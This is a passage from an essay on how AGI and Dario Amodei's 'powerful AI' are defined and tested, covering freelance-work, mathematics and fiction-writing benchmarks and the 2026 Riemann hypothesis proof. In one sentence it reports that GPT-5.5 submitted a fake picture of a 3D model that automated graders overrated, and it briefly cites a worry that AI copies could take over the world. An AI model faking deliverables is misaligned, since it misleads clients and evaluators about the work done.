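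*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model can match people's efficiency without having formed the same concepts. Astra's notes offer some evidence on this point. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. So it was tracking the rules of the games, though few people would use algebra to do so.

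### A test built from freelance jobs

OpenAI's definition leads to a more direct test, which is to give a system work that someone has already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, data analysis and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

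Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Trained human evaluators compare its product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

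| Date | Best result reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Changes in how the models were tested explain part of this progress. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, says that the testers had added a second agent that inspected each product like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. The testers had to stop after 218 of the 240 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed all the rest, its score of 14.6% would still have been the highest at the time.

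The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is remarkable, but a score of 41.3% still doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. The score covers less than half of the projects in the index, and a system can pass a project by matching the professional without outperforming them.

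The automation rate also counts a $50 job the same as a $5,000 one. The average project cost $633, more than three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total value. A system that completed mostly cheap projects could automate 41% of the projects but earn a much smaller share of the money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate how many dollars' worth of work each agent completes.

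On the other hand, a score of 100% would be far more than any person could achieve. The freelancers are specialists, and an architect asked to produce an animated video would usually fail. Even a second architect wouldn't always match the first one's work. So the index can measure how much of this work a machine could take over, but it has no natural threshold for human-level ability.

### What an employer would accept

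Epoch AI has tried the same idea on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, in which the model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available points.

The next round tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

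A model can earn about four-fifths of the points and never pass because the points are for parts of a task, while an employer has to accept or reject the whole. A report with accurate data and clear charts that misses the most important finding would score well, but a manager would still send it back. Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

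The result depends on whose standard the testers apply. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch, a single research organization, designed the tasks and set the standard itself, and its employees are probably better at this work than most people in similar jobs elsewhere. The study is strong evidence that today's models cannot replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence about office work in general.

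### How one model can score 98% and 21%

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's results on other tests are much less even.

| Test | What earns credit | GPT-6 Astra |
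|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | finishing unfamiliar games in few moves | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | a correct answer | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | completing tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch's own tasks | meeting parts of a marking scheme | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | a product as good as a professional's | about 21% |

These results are compatible because the tasks require different things. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a computer can check the answer, so it also suits reinforcement learning well. A freelance project may need a 3D model that looks right to a client, and no program can reliably check whether it does.

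Long projects also have more points at which an error can ruin the result. Suppose a project has 30 independent steps, the system gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Real projects aren't this simple, so the match with Astra's score is a coincidence. The example only shows that a system can be very good at every part of a job and still usually fail to complete the whole job.

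The percentages aren't on a common scale either. A model that did nine-tenths of every project perfectly would get 90% under a marking scheme like Epoch's, but could get 0% on the Remote Labor Index. We can also learn little about human level from most of these scores without knowing what people would score. Very few people could solve even one FrontierMath problem, so nearly everyone would score far below Astra on it without being less intelligent than Astra in the ordinary sense.

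A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), says that Astra matches or beats people where the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails in long workflows with vague goals, which fits the results so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tried a range of ambitious tasks on Fable 5.2 and called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Under Hassabis's stricter definition, a jagged system would not count as AGI.

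### Comparing Astra with tests since Turing

A judge might hope that many tests would settle what a single one can't. A week after the September claims, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. That year, Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people are paid for, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires it to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

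Astra's results on this list are patchy. It scored very high on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, and in the middle range on several tests of computer use and professional work. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. These gaps neither support nor refute Greg Brockman's claim.

The Society also had to decide which achievements belonged to Astra. OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of the AGI claims. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it. Crediting one system with the abilities of several would be a mistake, especially when the claim is about how much a single system can do.

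Even a complete table wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because the tests are based on different ideas of AGI. Counting how many Astra has passed would hide the choice between those ideas. Making coffee requires a body, but many definitions of AGI don't require one. Chollet thinks Turing never meant the imitation game as a literal test, and that it leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who don't have one. Nilsson's test is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and the Remote Labor Index is a partial version of Nilsson's test. Someone who accepts that definition should give the Remote Labor Index result far more weight than the imitation game.

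### How the tests wear out

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation believed that ARC-AGI-3 was the only general test of its kind that AI hadn't saturated, meaning that scores weren't yet too high to distinguish good systems from one another. It remained unsaturated for about six months. Suppose two companies had signed a contract that March defining AGI as a score of 99% on the private games. By September they would have been disputing which harness counted, and the foundation would have told them that neither harness's score proved AGI.

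ARC Prize intends to keep replacing its tests as AI improves, and is considering how to measure open-ended innovation. Replacing the tests is sensible for researchers, who need to know what machines still can't do, but less helpful to anyone who needs a fixed threshold.

Training on similar problems can also make a test less useful, even when the test's questions are secret. The foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes. Making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones should help, but the foundation can't see what companies use for training.

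Tests of paid work are harder to exhaust in this way, but they tend to cover work that is easy to grade. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason why benchmark scores run ahead of AI's economic effects. Mazeika and colleagues paid human evaluators to avoid the problem, but still had to leave out server programming, which their review website couldn't display, and search engine optimization, which takes too long to show results. AI grading doesn't solve this yet. 新智元 reports that automated graders overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model itself.

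The choice of jobs matters as much as the grading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, test only fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology, and omit others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark and, in the same month, finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both sets of tasks involve valuable work, but the results would lead an employer to choose different models.

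All these tests are poor at measuring work that people do together. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people, and made sure that each brief contained enough information to finish the job alone. But most employees ask what the client really wants, show a colleague a draft, and find out halfway through that the plan has changed. A complete brief makes the work easier for a system that wouldn't have known what to ask, while one that would have asked good questions gets no credit for it and loses the help that a human worker would normally have. Testers could let the system question a client during the project, but they would then have to give every system, and every person it competes with, equally helpful answers.

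## Dropping the comparison: what Dario Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers not to say "AGI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, he calls it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He offers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead, and has mostly used the first. "Powerful AI" doesn't mention people, but his definition still measures machines against them. Five of its six properties refer to a human being of some kind, from a Nobel Prize winner to a smart employee.

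### The six properties

Amodei pictures powerful AI as similar to today's language models, though it might consist of several models working together. He used to work in biology and is especially hopeful about what such a system could do there, so a biology lab is a useful example of what each property adds.

**Intelligence.** The system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" has to mean a level of ability rather than a group of people who could be tested. By "intelligence" Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He knows that researchers disagree about whether this is one ability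 or many, but doesn't address the question here. With this property alone, the system would be a brilliant adviser to the lab, but somebody would have to type in the questions and act on the answers.

**Interfaces.** The system can use everything a person has when working from home, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. This lets it order chemicals, watch a recording of an experiment and write to a supplier. The strictest requirement in the definition is easy to miss here: the system does all these things with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". That is "Superhuman", the top level on DeepMind's grid. Taken literally, this requirement excludes a machine that beats every living biologist at biology but makes videos only as well as a good professional. Amodei may not have meant to set the bar that high, but he kept the sentence when he reprinted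 the definition 15 months later.

**Autonomy.** The system can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and do it alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. A professor could request a study of a protein and look at the results two weeks later. The Remote Labor Index can't test whether a system asks for clarification when necessary, because its briefs don't require any.

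Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Where there are no robots, it can tell people which experiments to run, much as a professor does with graduate students. It doesn't have to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or mend a pipe, so Amodei's definition is less demanding in this respect than the one in OpenAI's charter, which also covers physical work.

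Amodei's "powerful AI" can run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, about 60 times as long. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 10 million people, and at a hundred times human speed as much as 100 million.

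This requirement depends little on how well the model thinks. A company could train a model that met every other condition and still fail this one because it had enough chips for only 50,000 copies. In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei explained why he cares about the number of copies. Companies already run thousands of copies of a model soon after training it, but he said people outside the field tend to imagine that a company will build one such machine and then slowly make more.

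The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs. Without cooperation, a lab running a million copies would have many of them repeating one another's failed experiments. Some delays would remain even with cooperation, because cells take time to divide and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amodei summarizes this list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he called that an "evocative phrase" and added that it was like a country of "genius remote workers". The second version is less catchy but describes the list better, because remote workers also depend on other people for hands-on tasks such as lab work.

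### His objections to "AGI"

Amodei's first objection to "AGI" in the footnote is that the term is imprecise, which he explained more fully to Fridman. He asked listeners to imagine that in 1995, as chips got faster, everyone had kept saying that "someday we're going to have supercomputers" which would sequence the genome. Computers did get faster and did sequence the genome, but people never passed a threshold where a new type of computation began. Amodei believes in AGI if it means that AI will keep improving until it is smarter than people and then improve further, but he considers the term a meaningless buzzword if it means "some discrete or separate thing".

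As in the problem of the heap, no single added chip turns an ordinary computer into a supercomputer. The analogy is good, but it doesn't show that a threshold is useless. American export rules in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by a fixed speed, and officials raised the figure as ordinary machines caught up. They could use the threshold without believing that computers became different in kind at that speed.

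His complaint about hype became harsher over the next year. At Davos in January 2025, he told CNBC that AGI was a "marketing term", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"*. That July, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology podcast about company leaders who say they have achieved AGI and are moving on to superintelligence (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025; also covered by Fortune, 2025). He called both terms "totally meaningless" and compared them to something "designed to activate people's dopamine". Greg Brockman made the kind of claim Amodei was criticizing 14 months later, when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

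Amodei can defend the claim that "AGI" is imprecise, but calling it "totally meaningless" is still an overstatement, since even a vague word has clear cases. He understood the term well enough in 2024 to tell Fridman that in one sense he believed in it.

He objects to "sci-fi baggage" because he worries that people who talk about AI in the style of science fiction bring in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable, and that everyone outside a small subculture finds the style off-putting or unreal. He does not claim that uploaded minds and space colonies are impossible. Yet he ends *Machines of Loving Grace* by discussing a science fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, admitting in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule, and he opens his next long essay with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens.

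Amodei also dislikes the religious tone of some talk about the world after AGI. He writes that some company leaders and public figures sound as if it were their mission to bring that world about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see a practical technical goal that way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes the same criticism of pessimists who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He blames some of the most sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that politically polarized the subject.

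Neither passage is strictly an argument for a new term, because people could preach about powerful AI just as easily. But Amodei was right about the tone, since Brockman himself has called AGI a "spiritual concept".

### A threshold after all

Amodei drops the name AGI but still uses a threshold. He defines powerful AI in order to fix "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He forecasts that within five to ten years of that point, if all goes well, AI could help to defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. A few weeks after publishing this, he told Fridman that there is no point at which anyone passes a threshold. The blogger Schacht remarked that Amodei denies there is a discrete point and then gives one of the best descriptions of an almost discrete point that Schacht had read.

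The two statements can both be right. Amodei denies that progress has a natural break, and he picks a point along it to give his forecast a starting date. Legislators similarly set the age of adulthood at eighteen, although people mature gradually.

His argument also depends on specifying how much intelligence he means. He rejects the idea that a superhuman machine would transform the world within days, because experiments take time, data can be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He also rejects the view that better intelligence would add very little. In biology, he estimates, perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for over half of all progress, and the same few researchers often make several of them. That suggests skill matters more than luck, so he thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented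 researchers. To assess that estimate, a reader needs to know how talented and how numerous the extra researchers would be, which the six properties specify.

The six properties don't supply a date, though, because on a smooth curve there is no reason to expect them to arrive together. Suppose a system surpasses Nobel winners in 2027, but its copies can't cooperate reliably until 2030. If we count from the first date, the results are due between 2032 and 2037. If we count from the arrival of the last property, they are due between 2035 and 2040. In 2038 a critic could call the forecast wrong while a defender said it had two years left. Amodei never says that all six properties are necessary, though that is the natural reading of a definition. Some of the benefits would also come before the count started, since a system that is merely good at biology can already speed up biology.

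### A higher bar, over a narrower range

Amodei's standard is far above both Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" and DeepMind's "Competent" level. A machine that did every office job as well as the median professional could put millions of people out of work, and many researchers would call it AGI, but it would not meet Amodei's standard for powerful AI. Replacing one term with the other therefore changes the level of ability required.

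Reporters sometimes replace "powerful AI" with "AGI". Windows Central wrote that Amodei had predicted AGI for 2026 or 2027, but he had told Fridman that if you "just eyeball the rate" of improvement, you get powerful AI by then. He called this totally unscientific, said he didn't fully believe it and thought a mild delay was most likely. He also predicted, correctly, that people would repeat the dates without the warnings. Windows Central's version made his forecast sound more confident and less ambitious than it was.

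Although the bar for "powerful AI" is higher, it requires fewer abilities. When Kantrowitz objected that language models don't keep learning after training, Amodei imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who could never read another textbook or absorb new information. Ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs, he said. He added that models would probably overcome this limitation anyway, since nothing in principle prevents a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system without long-term memory storage can't be AGI, however many copies of it there are. Amodei is instead interested in what a large population of machines could accomplish, and a population can make up for weaknesses that would severely limit an individual.

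His other suggested name, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", doesn't fit the definition especially well. An expert is usually less accomplished than a Nobel Prize winner, and science and engineering don't include writing novels. His wording also varies when he speaks.

| Occasion | What the system can do | When he thought it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | as early as 2026, or much later |
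| Davos, January 2025 | better than almost all humans at almost everything | perhaps 2027, perhaps somewhat later |
| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | within two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | as in October 2024 | in as little as one to two years, or considerably later |

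The Davos version is hard to tell apart from an ordinary definition of AGI. "Almost all humans" could mean the 99th percentile, and "almost everything" is wider than "most relevant fields". Nobody should hold a speaker to every word of an interview, but anyone checking one of these forecasts has to choose a version, and only the one in the essays is worded carefully enough to use.

### From hopes to risks

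In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the best place to start was by "being precise about what level of AI we are talking about". He repeated the six properties, this time to mark the level at which AI raises "civilizational concerns". He asked readers to picture a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel winner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that Amodei thought such a country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, with a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

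The metaphor of a country suggests that the copies could have a government and a policy, but the definition's sixth property requires only that they be able to work together. That ability doesn't imply that millions of copies would share an aim, or that the aim would be a bad one, and the danger of a takeover depends heavily on both.

A single threshold may also be wrong for both purposes, because some dangers could come from AI much less capable than a country of geniuses. Amodei gave an example at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into levels based on the biosafety levels for handling germs. A model reaches the third level if it could help an unskilled person do things, for example with biological weapons, that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. Amodei said Anthropic's models might reach that level the same year. Anthropic therefore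 has narrower thresholds for deciding what precautions a model needs, much as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's cyber capabilities.

Anthropic has used "powerful AI" to tell governments what to prepare for. In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, it said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It repeated the first four properties in slightly softer form, with abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, but left out the millions of copies and their cooperation. The omission is odd in a document about national planning, because the number of copies is what would make the system resemble a country.

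### What others at Anthropic and elsewhere call it

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has a different objection to "AGI". In January 2026 she told CNBC that the concept was useful many years ago for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, but that "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that". Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports her main example, which was that Claude could write code about as well as many of Anthropic's own engineers, though it still couldn't do many things people can. She concluded that the concept was "maybe not wrong, but just outdated".

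Her view is close to Helen Toner's and easier to defend than her brother's, because a milestone has to mean something before anyone can surpass it. But coding is a poor example of a definition that a system has already met, because it is one field and nearly all the definitions set out earlier require breadth.

Outside Anthropic, the term "powerful AI" has been slow to catch on, though Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has spread more. "Maybe we're stuck with the terms and my efforts to change them are futile," Amodei told Fridman, who later asked him for a date for "AGI, A.K.A. powerful AI, A.K.A. super useful AI". When Amodei appeared with Demis Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, the World Economic Forum's podcast introduced the subject as AGI, "smarter than humans at just about everything". A month later, the Dwarkesh Podcast published an interview with him in which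 one chapter title refers to AGI being imminent and another to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In mid-September 2026, shortly after Brockman and Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Amodei gave an interview about the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) leads with his remark that the exponential rate of development is a "warning sign" and that "We need to slow down". This is consistent with what he told Fridman about supercomputers. Someone who thinks the rate of progress matters most can warn about it without deciding which level of capability counts as AGI.

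Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing followed in October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that, alongside the usual warnings, the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the full text and thought Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. He thought the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Amodei doesn't mention this ability in his six properties, but he wrote in a 2024 footnote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, though with a smaller effect than people might imagine.

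## Judging whether a system is "powerful AI", and whether the term is better

Read literally, Amodei's definition excludes every system of late 2026. His second property requires a system to be more skilled than the world's most capable people at everything a person can do remotely, and even Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If all six properties are necessary, lacking this one is enough to disqualify a system. On a looser reading, whether any system qualifies is a much closer call, and the answer depends on phrases that Amodei did not define precisely.

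The table applies each property to Anthropic's Claude models, which have produced most of the relevant evidence.

| Property | What would count | What the evidence shows | What can't be checked as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | better work than Nobel-level people do in most of the named fields | met in mathematics, with some human guidance; strong in programming; not shown for novels | which fields are "relevant", and which prizewinner to beat |
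| Interfaces | more skill than the best people at all remote work | has the interfaces, lacks the skill | who is the world's most capable person at ordering materials |
| Autonomy | finishing tasks of up to several weeks alone, with sensible questions | works for days at a time | how a "smart employee" would behave |
| Control of equipment | operating tools, robots or lab equipment through a computer | met in a minimal sense | how well, and how much equipment |
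| Copies and speed | millions of copies on the training computers, at 10 to 100 times human speed | plausible, but companies don't publish the figures | whether "speed" means reading or finishing a job |
| Cooperation | millions of copies working together | teams of dozens | what working "in the same way humans would" requires |

"Claude" names a family of models, which complicates every row. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version produced one of the year's notable results. As with Astra and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the model customers can buy did not produce that result.

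### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence for the first property came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running the proof through two independently written checkers. Neither found an error, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

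Amodei used "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" to illustrate his first property of powerful AI, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved theorem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that shortly before the announcement, a public forecast still put a proof around 2035. As recently as July, the forecast date had been in the 2040s.

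By Alpöge's account, both he and Claude contributed to the work. He had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His main example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function equals zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians. He also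 admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, and he published before he fully understood the argument.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. The guidance did matter, but Nobel Prize winners also get ideas from colleagues, so needing a collaborator doesn't show that a system is less able than they are. Marcus also had heard of no new techniques in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of the chain.

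In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". One collaboration isn't enough to support that claim, but there is other evidence.

An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had unintentionally improved a partial result. Claude then volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the staff did little more than tell it to "keep going". The number theorist James Maynard said at the time that none of these approaches could lead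 to the hypothesis itself, and the November proof did use a different approach.

The difference between August and November can't all be credited to Alpöge, because the model may have improved in between and other people's results were available by November. The timeline in Alpöge's statement begins on October 6 with a step that Mowshowitz identifies as an OpenAI announcement, and ends on November 16. A fair experiment would run Claude several times from the same starting point, with and without a mathematician of Alpöge's ability. Nobody can now run that experiment on this problem, because the proof will be in future models' training data.

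Other results of 2026 needed less guidance. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a model then on public sale, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that Fable worked alone on this 87-year-old problem, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture after a prompt that was mainly an instruction not to give up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios that Claude's August work showed it could do "interesting mathematical research" and not only solve problems people gave it.

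These results leave little doubt about AI's ability in mathematics, but their implications for biology or engineering are less certain. Marcus points out that Claude could rely on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine has nothing similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Both think progress depends on whether a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much important work can be checked this way.

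Proving a theorem may also not be enough. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with help from three companies' models, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A Lean version shortened to 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original, appeared within five days. We would expect a great mathematician to explain a result as well as establish it, but Amodei's wording requires only the proof.

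### Extremely good novels

Amodei's next example is writing "extremely good novels". Literature has a Nobel Prize, so this is one of the few examples where his comparison with a prizewinner could be literal. This ability is also much harder to test, because readers have no tool that checks a novel's quality the way Lean checks a proof's correctness.

The available evidence is mostly unfavourable. *If you think AI can write your book* (Bransford, 2026) describes literary agents and journals struggling with so much bad AI fiction, and editors whose clients want them to make machine-written novels sound human. Bransford, who writes and edits books, grants that AI can have interesting ideas but says it is not good at writing a book. However, the bad fiction is a poor sample because it shows what people get with little effort, while Amodei's definition concerns the best the system can do.

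A study from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill is more systematic. Губайловский, in *Почему художественная литература совсем не удается ИИ*, a Russian article on why AI fails at fiction, reports that the researchers analysed thousands of texts with an evaluation system called CASPER. They found that models simplify characters' psychology to reach a predictable ending, which leaves the characters without mystery. This is a serious fault in a novel, but the finding describes what models tend to write, and a skilled user who asked for several drafts might get something better.

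Good AI novels could also exist without anyone knowing, because authors have strong reasons to hide them. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, reports that publishers have cut ties with authors accused of using AI, even as a new French prize sets out to honour machine-made novels. Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) describes how a novelist lost a place on the long list for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, after a pseudonymous account posted a result from the AI detector Pangram that classed the whole book as machine-written. The novelist denies this and says the first draft dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The publishers also dispute the claim. If the accusation were true, a machine would have written a novel that impressed a demanding jury, but it remains unproven, so the case can't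 count as evidence either way.

Ethan Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 suggests that the model may lack the ability to notice flaws in its own work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the syllabus and built a website that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but it hadn't noticed either one itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether the fault lay with the model's taste or with his instructions. A novelist has to notice such problems without being told, hundreds of times in one book.

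In a better test, judges would compare unpublished novels by machines and prizewinning authors without knowing who wrote which. They would still have to decide how many wins make a novel "extremely good". A system could also lose every comparison and still meet the first property, because writing is only one of the five fields Amodei names and he requires only "most" fields.

### Working alone and in teams

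Anthropic's *Claude Fable* (2026) advertises that Fable 5 can work for days at a time, planning in stages and delegating to other agents. Some of the company's projects fit that description. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic used Claude to turn Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into a form that a computer can check. The job was enormous, but it had a fixed goal and constant feedback from the checker.

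Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a less well-defined task when he told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments and asked Mollick whether it could start sending them requests for records. Amodei's third property requires a system to ask such questions, as a smart employee would. Mollick stopped it there because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them good value. He suspects the business would need a few hours of human work a week, so he doubts that Fable could run it alone.

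The length of a task is also ambiguous. Amodei writes of tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks to complete" without saying whether he means the time a person would need or the time the system would need. A job that takes a person ten weeks would take one week for a system ten times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was instructed to spend at least eight hours on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, but it returned a proof after one hour.

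The fourth property is the easiest to meet because it sets no standard of skill. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with lights, a knob and a joystick into a game console. Fable worked out how to control the hardware without public instructions and wrote six games for it. The keyboard counts as a physical tool controlled through a computer, though it is simpler than the equipment in a biology lab.

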